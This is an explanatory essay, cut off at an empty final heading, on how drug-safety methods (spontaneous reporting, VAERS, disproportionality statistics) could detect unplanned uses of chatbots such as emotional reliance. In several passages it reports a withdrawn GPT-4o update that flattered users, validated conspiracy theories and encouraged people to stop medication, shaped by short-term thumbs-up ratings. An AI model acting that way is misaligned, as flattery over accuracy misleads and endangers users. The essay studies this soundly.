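# Detecting Unanticipated Uses of Deployed AI Systems: Lessons from Drug Safety

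## Unplanned uses of AI systems and how drug safety handles unknown effects

A general-purpose AI system, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. Its provider (the company that runs the system and holds its usage data) tests it before release on the tasks and dangers its staff have thought of, and people then find other uses for it. An unanticipated use is one, helpful or harmful, that the provider neither planned for nor tested before release. Any harm from such a use may take months to appear.

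Drug regulators face a similar problem. A medicine typically goes on sale after trials on one or two thousand people, and doctors then prescribe it to far more, sometimes for conditions that no trial covered. Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting the harms that appear afterwards. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), the European Union's glossary for the field, explicitly extends that work to use outside the terms of a drug's approval. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents medical reporting systems as an example for monitoring AI after release. It is harder to say how much of the example applies to AI, because chatbots differ from drugs in ways that affect the method.

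### Why tests before release miss uses

The main difficulty in testing for unplanned uses is that the person writing the test must first think of the use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the diversity of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a system can fail. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) write in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* that a technology with close to a billion users will inevitably have unpredictable effects.

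Even where a test exists, a good score may not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories, yet the models scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard benchmarks. Warmth is presumably part of what attracts people looking for comfort, so they may be drawn to the models that make more of these errors.

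In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) think providers should list more of the possible uses of their systems than they do now. Safety planning has to cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses, but most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but fail to do it. That seems right for uses that a careful person could have foreseen, but less convincing for uses that barely exist at release and grow later.

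OpenAI, ChatGPT's provider, withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why and lists the checks the company ran before a release: automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests, and a trial of the new version on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process, and the company conceded that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus". The small trial tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. These measures could miss emotional reliance, because a person who is coming to depend on a chatbot will probably rate it well and come back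 often.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the first results. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507, meaning that its replies met OpenAI's standard in about half of the test conversations, and the October version scored 0.976. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the August score doesn't measure how often the model failed in everyday use. Still, OpenAI released the August version without this test among its standard checks.

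### New uses, misuse and malfunction

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class emotional dependence as a systemic risk, under threats to human autonomy. Using a chatbot to write scam emails is malicious use, and a chatbot that invents a drug dosage is malfunctioning. A widower might ask a chatbot for help with probate letters and, a year later, be talking to it every night. He means no harm, and the chatbot may be working as its designers intended.

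The European Medicines Agency's glossary draws similar distinctions. Off-label use is intentional use for a medical purpose outside the terms of a drug's approval, for instance in a different condition, age group or dose. Misuse is intentional and inappropriate. A medication error is an unintended failure in the treatment process. Off-label use is the most similar to an unanticipated use of AI, because its definition doesn't specify whether the use is good or bad. A doctor who prescribes off-label may help the patient a great deal.

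In practice, malfunctions and unplanned uses can overlap. OpenAI wrote that the update it withdrew could validate doubts and reinforce negative emotions in ways the company had not intended. This malfunction could well push people further into an emotional use that nobody planned. An investigator has to look at the user's intent and the system's behaviour separately, and may find something wrong with one, both or neither.

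### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means depending on an AI system for comfort, companionship or emotional stability. It begins when a person needs a chatbot in order to calm down, or turns to it as a main source of company. Asking a chatbot how to word an apology is seeking advice, and telling it about a bad day is seeking support, but neither is reliance by itself.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, draw the same distinction and add another. They write that seeking support does not by itself imply reliance, and that reliance is not inherently a problem but becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive or exclusive, or starts to erode the person's autonomy. They studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adults from Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion services. Behaviours linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and observable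 harm in 10.5%. These rates cannot be generalised to all chatbot users because the donors were volunteers on companion services, and transcripts miss any harm that the user never mentions. Even so, the gap between the two rates is wide enough to show that counting reliant behaviour does not measure how often harm occurs.

OpenAI defines emotional reliance more narrowly, as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This is closer to what Nguyen and colleagues call overreliance. Estimates depend heavily on the definition. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) relays a Washington Post analysis in which around 10% of ChatGPT conversations seemed to be about emotions, while OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened attachment. The first figure is a share of conversations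 and the second a share of users, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless, but most conversations about emotions evidently fall well short of what OpenAI counts as attachment.

On Replika, emotional use is what the provider is selling. On ChatGPT it was an unanticipated use, at least in its early growth. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it began a joint project with researchers at MIT. Nor do people always set out to form an attachment: Bengio and colleagues point to research in which relationships with ordinary assistants grew unintentionally out of work tasks. OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance, so the use has stopped being unanticipated there. That makes it a good case for judging detection methods, since one can check which of them would have picked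 it up sooner. (Dai and colleagues, for one, found emotional posts on a ChatGPT forum rising from soon after the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024.)

### What drug trials miss

Companies size drug trials mainly to show that the drug works, and collect whatever safety information those trials happen to produce. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers the 200 new medicines that the European Union approved centrally between 2000 and 2010. The median number of people who had taken the drug before approval was 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for medicines against rare diseases.

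A trial with 1,708 people can miss a rare harm entirely. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that a trial with *n* people contains no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 1,708, that chance is about 18% for a harm that affects one person in 1,000 and about 71% for one that affects one in 5,000. Even if a case does appear, the drug may not have caused it, because most harms also occur in people who never took the drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 23,511 people in each arm to reliably detect a doubling of an event with an incidence of one in 1,000. They put the requirement at roughly 30,000 per arm for the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which a later pooled analysis suggested raised the odds of a heart attack by about 43%.

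Slow effects are even harder to detect. The international guideline for medicines that people take long term recommends data on only 300 patients who have used the medicine for six months and 100 who have used it for a year. Of 84 such medicines, about four in five met that standard, but 49 had fewer than 1,000 people with a full year of recorded use. If a harm affects one user in a hundred and appears only around the end of the first year, there is a 37% chance that a group of 100 would contain no cases.

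Trials also leave out some of the people and purposes a drug will later serve. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)* notes that trials rarely enrol pregnant women, children or the elderly, and that they monitor the drug under ideal conditions, without the forgotten doses and other errors of everyday life. *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* lists off-label prescribing as another reason trials miss adverse reactions. A trial of a drug for one disease doesn't include patients with the other disease for which doctors will later prescribe it.

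The painkiller rofecoxib, which has since left the market, is the standard example of a drug found to be harmful after approval. *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications* recounts that US regulators approved it in 1999, that it quickly became a best-seller worldwide, and that larger trials then showed it raised cardiovascular risk.

How often approval misses a safety problem depends on what counts as a problem. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs* estimates that about 10% of drugs on the market cause serious reactions. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites analyses in which about a third of novel drugs from 2001 to 2010 later needed a significant safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* finds some safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval,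 at a median of 2.2 years. Most of those actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Withdrawals took longer. For drugs launched after 1960 that regulators or makers later withdrew, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of four years from launch to the first published report of a reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal.

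An AI provider can run a million simulated conversations overnight, so it doesn't lack test subjects as a drug maker does, but both are short of time for testing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations judge one reply at a time, and that a single supportive reply may be appropriate even if a long series of them, each encouraging the user to withdraw from other people, is not.

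### From report to action

Regulators' response to effects that trials missed often starts with a spontaneous report, an account of a suspected harm that someone sends in unprompted, not as part of a study. One report rarely settles whether the product caused the harm, so regulators look for a signal, which is information suggesting a possible new link between a product and an effect. A signal is strong enough to justify investigation but does not prove the link. The formal definition of a signal, in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), covers beneficial effects as well as adverse ones.

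Under the same guideline, someone first detects a possible signal by reading case reports, running statistics on them, or both. Reviewers then check whether the evidence justifies continuing. They remove duplicate reports and consider how many people took the drug, whether the timing fits, whether higher doses go with more reactions, and whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient resumed it. A designated regulator then has 30 days to decide whether to refer the signal to the agency's risk assessment committee. Referral does not mean that the drug caused the harm. The committee ranks the signal by its likely effect on public health, assesses all the available evidence and recommends a response, ranging from no action to withdrawing the drug. A separate urgent procedure applies if a company finds a serious enough problem, such as an unexpected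 rise in deaths during a study.

Duijnhoven and colleagues observe that spontaneous reporting can detect rare effects but fails for common illnesses that take a long time to develop, because patients and doctors have to notice a connection before they can report it. Loneliness is also common and builds slowly, so waiting for complaints may not reveal harm from emotional reliance on AI systems.

### Matching the terms

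For health products built on AI, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) already recommends a similar loop, in which monitoring after release informs the requirements and tests for the next version. Applying drug regulators' methods to AI more generally first requires matching their terms to equivalents in AI.

| Drug safety | AI systems | In the case of emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
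| Drug | Model version | GPT-4o as OpenAI served it on a given date |
| Approved purpose | Intended use | Help with writing, coding or finding information |
| Dose | Intensity of use | Messages per day, and for how many months |
| Adverse event | User harm | Withdrawal from friends; distress when access ends |
| Prescription data | Usage logs | Conversations with their dates and accounts |

The match breaks down in three places. To begin with, models change without notice. A drug's active ingredient stays the same from one year to the next, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o within a year of its launch and did not proactively announce the one of April 2025, because it expected the change to be subtle. A person who blames "ChatGPT" for something that developed over six months may have used several different products in that time. The provider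 can match dates to versions. Outsiders often cannot. (There is a small consolation. When the date of a change is public, researchers can compare users before and after it, rather as doctors watch what happens when a patient stops a drug.)

Chatbots also have no equivalent of the clinician who chooses a prescription drug's purpose and dose, may see the patient again, and can report a suspected reaction. The European Medicines Agency gives such a report more weight if the health professional who sent it judged the reaction possibly related to the drug. Chatbot conversations are a far richer record of use than any prescription, but they include only what users chose to type about the rest of their lives.

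One AI product also has countless uses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week "across every culture and context", all with the same default personality. A drug is approved for named conditions, so a regulator can tell at once that any other use is off-label. A chatbot that offers help with anything has no such list, so the definition of an unanticipated use depends on what the provider planned and tested, not on what it permitted. The range of uses also obscures the denominator, the number of people or conversations exposed, which is needed to turn a count of reports into a rate. Fifty complaints about emotional reliance should be compared with the number of people who use the system for comfort, because they would look trivial against all 500 million users. That number can't be estimated until someone notices that people use the system this way.

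Several kinds of evidence can help detect unplanned uses and their effects. Users send spontaneous reports, and disproportionality analysis tests whether an effect comes up more often in reports about one product than in reports about the others in the same database. Prescription records reveal off-label drug use, and usage clustering, which automatically groups similar conversations, can reveal unplanned uses of AI. Providers can measure signs of reliance in their own logs, outside researchers can study public posts and donated chats, and randomised experiments can test whether emotional use causes harm.

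## What users' own reports can reveal

Anyone in the United States who suspects that a vaccine has made someone ill can report it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). VAERS staff don't look for cases themselves, so they depend on these reports. Chatbot users could report problems too, and already do in a disorganised way. How much their reports reveal depends on how the reports are handled and on which users never send one.

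### The path of a VAERS report

Suppose a father reports that his teenage son had chest pains three days after a vaccination. *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes how such a report is handled. On the form, the father gives the boy's age and medical history, the vaccine and its date, when the symptoms began and whether the boy has recovered. Staff at a private contractor then assign his description standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary, so that analysts can count differently worded reports together. These terms are not diagnoses. Staff accept every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event.

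If the boy went to hospital, his report counts as serious, as does any report of a death, a threat to life or a lasting disability. The contractor requests his hospital records and test results, and may write to the father a year later to ask whether the boy has recovered. CDC and FDA receive the whole updated database every working day. Physicians at the agencies read the serious reports, verify the diagnosis if they can, look for other explanations and note how long after the vaccination the symptoms began.

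The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) received about 30,000 US reports a year between 2011 and 2014, and 7% of them were serious. Health professionals sent 38% of the reports, manufacturers, which are legally required to forward the reports they receive, sent 30%, and patients and parents sent only 14%. A similar system for chatbots would have to rely mostly on users, who correspond to the patients and parents in VAERS.

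A count of reports means little until someone compares it with the number of cases that would have occurred anyway. For example, FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998, and within nine months VAERS had received reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction. The number of cases reported in the week after vaccination was approaching the number expected by chance. Because CDC knew that many cases are never reported to VAERS, this suggested that the true number was well above chance. CDC suspended its recommendation, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine shortly afterwards.

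### How myocarditis came to light

In 2021, VAERS reports helped link the new mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. ACIP (2021), the committee that advises CDC on vaccines, reviewed the events at an emergency meeting that June. The first reports came from Israel, where 148 people developed myocarditis around the time of vaccination between December 2020 and May 2021. Most were young men, and 121 of the cases followed a second dose. American reports began reaching VAERS in April. By 17 May, a working group of safety experts had relatively few reports but had already noticed that the patients were mostly adolescents and young adults, more often male, and typically fell ill within a week of vaccination, more often after the second dose than the first. A week later, the group found more cases among 16- to 24-year-olds than expected by chance. Within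 days, CDC published a notice, along with guidance to make sure clinicians reported any cases they saw.

By 11 June, when Americans had received about 296 million doses, VAERS held 1,226 reports of myocarditis. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes how CDC checked them. Its physicians compared each of the 484 reports about people under 30 received since the start of May with a case definition that required symptoms, an abnormal heart test and no other identifiable cause. When the paper was written, 323 had met the definition, and 291 of those patients were male.

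CDC also knew how many doses each age group had received, so it could turn the counts into rates. Males aged 12 to 29 had 40.6 reported cases per million second doses, compared with 2.4 among males aged 30 and over, counting only illness that began within seven days of the dose. Published background rates range from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 people a year, or at most about 2 per million a week, so the reported rate among the younger males was about 20 times the highest background rate.

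The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a more sophisticated system, had missed the problem. It contains the health records of over 12 million people a year, and CDC uses it to monitor a list of possible harms chosen in advance, including myocarditis. On 12 June the analysis for all ages still showed no signal, because the rate in the three weeks after a dose was barely higher than in the comparison group. The pattern in the unverified VAERS reports then led CDC to analyze people aged 12 to 39 alone, and in that group the rate was 3.5 times as high. (The confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 15.0, so the size of the increase was very uncertain.) The first analysis had missed the increase because it combined young men, in whom the harm was concentrated, with millions of older people.

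Israel detected the problem first, so VAERS should not get all the credit. The review *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance* attributes Israel's quick detection to a national monitoring system and criticises voluntary reporting for delays and missed cases.

ACIP concluded on 23 June that the benefits of vaccination clearly outweighed the risk of myocarditis. Gargano and colleagues estimate that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions for COVID-19 over four months and cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. The vaccines stayed in use, and FDA added the risk to the fact sheets that people receive before vaccination.

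### Collecting reports about AI systems

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting system for AI similar to VAERS. People who use an AI system, or are affected by someone else's use of it, would report experiences they believe were harmful. An administrator would combine the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and act on certain results. For instance, doctors might report individual mistakes by a medical note-taking tool. If the reports together showed that the tool tends to make mistakes when a patient must take a medicine on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and tell the manufacturer.

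Many existing complaint systems don't look for patterns across complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps a database of complaints about financial companies and forwards each one to the company concerned, which has to respond. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came out of the complaints taken together. Academics who analysed them in bulk did find problematic trends, so the data were good enough to reveal such patterns. The bureau had built the system to settle complaints one at a time, whereas VAERS staff look for reactions that come up abnormally often with a particular vaccine.

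This difference matters a great deal for emotional reliance. A single complaint that someone has stopped seeing friends since starting to talk to a chatbot looks like one person's misfortune, and the provider could meet the bureau's standard by replying with an apology and a list of helplines. But two hundred similar complaints about the same model version would be a signal.

The administrator can be the provider, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government or a charity. Dai and colleagues call these first-, second- and third-party administrators. A provider knows when it released each update, can quickly gather more data and can change the product itself, but it may define the problem too narrowly or ignore what it finds. An outsider has little information beyond the reports and can't fix anything directly, though it can apply pressure through the press or the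 courts. The hospital with its note-taking tool falls in between, because it doesn't own the product but is a paying customer and controls how its own doctors use it.

People who talk to a chatbot for comfort mostly do so at home on their own accounts, with no hospital or employer involved, so either the provider or outsiders would have to collect reports of emotional reliance. Outsiders have had mixed success elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports from YouTube users. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for the videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. Many such projects also rely on foundation grants and often end when the grants do.

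Dai and colleagues also think that analysts could have used VAERS to confirm sooner that young men were the group at risk of myocarditis, if they had broken the reports down by demographic group as they arrived. The method is reasonable in general, but here it could have saved less time than they suggest. ACIP's minutes show that the safety experts had seen the pattern by 17 May, when they had few reports to go on.

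### The flattering update and the delusions

For a few days in April 2025, Twitter (now X) served as a reporting system for ChatGPT. OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In between, users posted the model's responses. It uncritically praised virtually any idea, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Dai and colleagues found complaints that it had validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Some users noticed that it had become worse at quantitative tasks. Others deliberately provoked it with absurd or dangerous prompts and shared the results.

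No one had set up a way to combine these complaints, but Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts combined them anyway, by filling people's timelines with examples of the same fault until it was obvious that the fault was widespread and that people agreed it was bad.

OpenAI had its own feedback channel, but it may have made matters worse. The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models, and it said afterwards that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. A user who enjoys a compliment gives it a thumbs-up, so the ratings recorded approval of single replies, while the public complaints came from people who had thought about how the model was behaving.

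The complaints were about the model's manner, but they also drew attention to an unanticipated use. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people were turning to ChatGPT for advice on intimate matters more than they had a year earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025). The use was already well established, so the complaints hardly count as early detection, but they did make the company treat this use as something that needed care.

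This fault was unusually easy to report because it affected everyone, anyone could reproduce it with one prompt, and the results were often funny. A failure that affects a small group of users, or takes three months to develop, is less suited to a tweet.

At about the same time, threads on Reddit described people in severe mental health crises, with what appeared to be spiritual delusions brought on by ChatGPT, and national publications then took up the story. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links such accounts to the April update. The update can't be the whole explanation, because many of the cases had been going on for weeks and seemed to come from long series of conversations, as Dai and colleagues point out. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, but it did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October.

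Dai and colleagues offer two reasons for the slower response. Delusions are a more complex problem than flattery, and Reddit threads and magazine features present individual stories, which a company can treat as exceptions more easily than a timeline full of the same complaint. The first reason is probably more important, because OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring the previous model, but no earlier version was known to be free of the delusion problem. Two cases are too few to tell how much faster OpenAI would have responded if someone had tallied the Reddit reports.

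### Where reports about AI go now

Several organisations already collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts that database's entries into categories of risk. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news headlines around the world. Most entries are news events. One of them, Incident 1075, concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from how the police used the software, so the entry reveals little about how the software itself behaves. According to Dai and colleagues, such a collection can at most be used to tabulate roughly how often each kind of event made the news. Emotional reliance on AI makes the news when it ends in a death or a lawsuit, so a database built from headlines would contain those cases but almost none in which someone just gradually stopped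 going out.

Flaw disclosure is closer to individual reporting. Someone who finds a defect in an AI system tells the developer, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, and the developer repairs it. This works for a prompt that reliably produces a dangerous answer. But a woman who thinks her brother talks to a chatbot too much has no defect to demonstrate, and the developer may find nothing wrong with any single reply he received.

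People can also complain to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act and a United Nations resolution on AI both call for public feedback on systems after release, but Dai and colleagues describe these policies as only high-level. Unless an agency reviews its chatbot complaints together, each will get a separate reply, as complaints about banks do.

Clinicians can also publish case reports. One of the first American papers on myocarditis after vaccination, which ACIP discussed, described seven previously healthy males aged 14 to 19 who all developed myocarditis within four days of a second dose. Seven cases that similar can suggest a pattern. A psychiatrist could write a similar report on patients whose delusions grew in conversations with a chatbot, and could add the medical history that a Reddit post leaves out, including whether the patient had been ill before. But clinicians see only people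 who are unwell enough to seek help, and they learn about chatbot use only if they ask or the patient mentions it.

None of these channels combines users' reports about one system to show how that system behaves. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme in mainstream use that did this for AI.

### Who would report emotional reliance

Even in medicine, most harms go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions, so their findings could be checked against spontaneous reports. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. The median was 85% in studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug. Even life-threatening reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian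 study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, which causes the skin to come away. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

No standard factor converts the number of reports into the number of events. Shimabukuro and colleagues cite research in which voluntary reports captured 68% of the polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine and less than 1% of the rashes that followed the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Sixty reports could therefore represent about 90 events or more than 6,000. For myocarditis, CDC concluded that VAERS probably captured a high share of cases, because its rates were similar to those in health records. Doctors sent most of those reports, they had been told what to look for, and the illness usually began within days of an injection whose date they knew.

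Emotional reliance is hard to detect from users' reports because the person best placed to report it probably likes the chatbot and sees nothing to report. These users seem most likely to complain when the provider changes or withdraws the model, and their complaints will be about losing it. An administrator who files those complaints as product feedback would miss some of the best available evidence of reliance.

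Relatives may notice problems sooner. Dai and colleagues propose letting family and friends file reports, and give the example of a report that a model has spent two weeks telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one". A wife can see that her husband has stopped sleeping or no longer talks to anyone else, things he may never mention to the chatbot. But she usually can't see the conversations, and she may blame the chatbot for a depression that came first. A worse gap is that people who live alone and have lost touch with their families have no one to report on their behalf, and they are presumably among the most likely to rely on a chatbot for company.

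Publicity distorts the count in the other direction. VAERS received 10,000 reports about the swine flu pandemic vaccine in the 2009–2010 season, and Shimabukuro and colleagues give that vaccination programme as an example of stimulated reporting, a rise in reports that follows media attention. CDC's May 2021 notice about myocarditis must have had some of the same effect, and was partly meant to. A prominent article about chatbot delusions would probably lead many families to reinterpret something that happened months earlier, some of them correctly. The count would jump even if the harm had not become more common that month.

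Medical reviewers can deal with part of this by requesting records and applying a case definition. No blood test can confirm emotional reliance on a chatbot, but a transcript of the conversations often exists. If the user attaches it, a reviewer can see when the daily conversations began and so distinguish a new case from an old one that the family has only just recognised. In that respect, a chatbot report could be better evidence than most of what VAERS receives. Such a report would also be far more intrusive, and a relative usually can't supply the transcript without the user's consent.

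People will misread the raw numbers as well. VAERS publishes its reports with sensitive details removed, and in 2015 an online article used them to claim that the MMR vaccine had killed over 100 people in the United States in a decade. When CDC and FDA physicians examined the full records, they found many children with serious existing illnesses, as well as deaths that were probably unrelated to the vaccine, such as accidents. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many of them will divorce, fall ill or die every week, whatever the chatbot does. A public list of such events with a company's name on it would be easy to misread in the same way.

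A form that asks only about harm can also miss new uses, because many people who take up a new use are pleased with it. Posts about companionship and emotional support multiplied on r/ChatGPT in 2024, for example, but users who were happy with these uses would have had no reason to open a form headed "report a problem". European drug regulators count unexpected benefits as signals too, and an AI provider could likewise ask people what they use the system for as well as what went wrong.

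## Testing whether a kind of report is unusually common

When reports arrive faster than reviewers can read them, drug regulators decide which to read first partly by using disproportionality analysis, which looks for effects that are over-represented in the reports about one product. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends routinely producing disproportionality statistics for each combination of drug and event. The calculation uses only the reports, so it doesn't require knowing how many people used the product, a number that AI providers rarely publish.

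### The two-by-two table

Suppose a public database holds 20,000 reports about AI systems. Of these, 2,000 are about Model A, an invented chatbot, and 60 of those mention emotional reliance. The remaining 18,000 are about other systems, and 180 of those mention emotional reliance.

| | Mentions reliance | Does not mention it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | *a* = 60 | *b* = 1,940 | 2,000 |
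| All other systems | *c* = 180 | *d* = 17,820 | 18,000 |
| Whole database | 240 | 19,760 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of Model A's reports that mention reliance by the share of the other systems' reports that do:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (60 / 2,000) ÷ (180 / 18,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds where the PRR uses shares. It compares the number of reports that mention reliance with the number that don't:

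ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = (60 / 1,940) ÷ (180 / 17,820) ≈ 3.06

The two results are close because few reports mention reliance. If half of Model A's reports and a quarter of the other models' reports mentioned it, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

(Definitions vary a little. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, turn the PRR around and compare Model A's share of the reliance reports with its share of all other reports. That would give 2.55 here. The ROR is the same in both directions.)

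A third measure, the information component (IC), starts from the number of reports one would expect if reliance had nothing to do with which system a report is about. Model A accounts for a tenth of the database, so it should have about a tenth of the 240 reliance reports, or 24. It has 60, which is 2.5 times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because Model A's own reports push up the expected number. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected:

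IC = log₂(60 / 24) = log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32

An IC of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and each additional unit means twice as many.

### Small counts and thresholds

Suppose one of the other systems is a little-known app with only 10 reports, one of which mentions reliance. The expected number is 0.12, so the app has more than eight times as many as expected. That ratio is far higher than Model A's, but it depends on a single report. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, a plan for monitoring the safety of multiple sclerosis drugs, warns that chance occurrences of a rare event can easily produce false alarms in this way.

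Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that the product and the event are unrelated, and letting the reports shift that assumption. Ten reports can shift it only slightly, while 2,000 can shift it a long way. Estimates from small counts therefore end up closer to "no association", an effect that statisticians call shrinkage. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses a simple version that adds a half to both numbers:

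IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

For the little-known app, the ratio inside the brackets falls from 8.3 to 2.4. For Model A it barely moves, from 2.50 to 2.47. The two now look about equally suspicious, so analysts also calculate IC025, the lower end of the 95% interval around the IC:

IC025 = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

This comes to 0.88 for Model A and −2.5 for the app. Model A's excess is clearly more than chance would explain, while the app's single report is compatible with no excess.

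The gamma-Poisson shrinker, a more elaborate Bayesian method, uses the whole database to estimate how widely the ratios vary across drug-event pairs, and shrinks each ratio accordingly. It produces the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) for each pair, and EB05 is the lower end of a 90% interval around the EBGM.

Analysts then apply a threshold. The customary thresholds for the PRR come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which introduced the measure with data from the Yellow Card scheme, the United Kingdom's system for reporting drug reactions. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by Italian and Swedish specialists, lists the usual thresholds for all four measures.

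| Measure | Customary threshold | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4, and at least 3 reports | 3.0, about 59, and 60 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, and at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) | 2.28 and 60 reports |
| IC | IC025 above 0 | 0.88 |
| EBGM | EB05 of at least 2 | Requires the full database |

Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance alone would produce. *Clinical characteristics and pharmacovigilance signals of immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated cystitis and ureteritis*, a study of bladder inflammation in people taking certain cancer drugs, still uses the first three of these conventions.

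The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic. According to the European Medicines Agency, the different statistics perform about equally well once each has a suitable threshold. If the threshold is too low, reviewers get more false alarms than they can handle, and if it is too high, they learn of real harms late or never.

Even a sensible threshold produces mostly false leads. *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues) tested the ROR on the European Union's database of drug reactions and compared the results with a list of 37,154 known reactions. With a minimum of three serious reports, the method flagged 44,826 combinations of drug and event, of which about 10% matched a known reaction. Raising the minimum to five reports cut the number of flags by a third and increased the share that matched to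 about 14%. For reactions discovered only after approval, which are the closest equivalent to the effects of an unanticipated use, the share was 3% with the three-report minimum. Some of the unmatched flags may be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet, so the false alarm rate is probably somewhat lower than these figures imply.

The method also flagged only 12% of the known reactions, mostly because four out of five had no serious report in the database. A better formula could not have found those. Among the 7,222 reactions that had at least one serious report, the method flagged about 62%.

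### How one product can hide another

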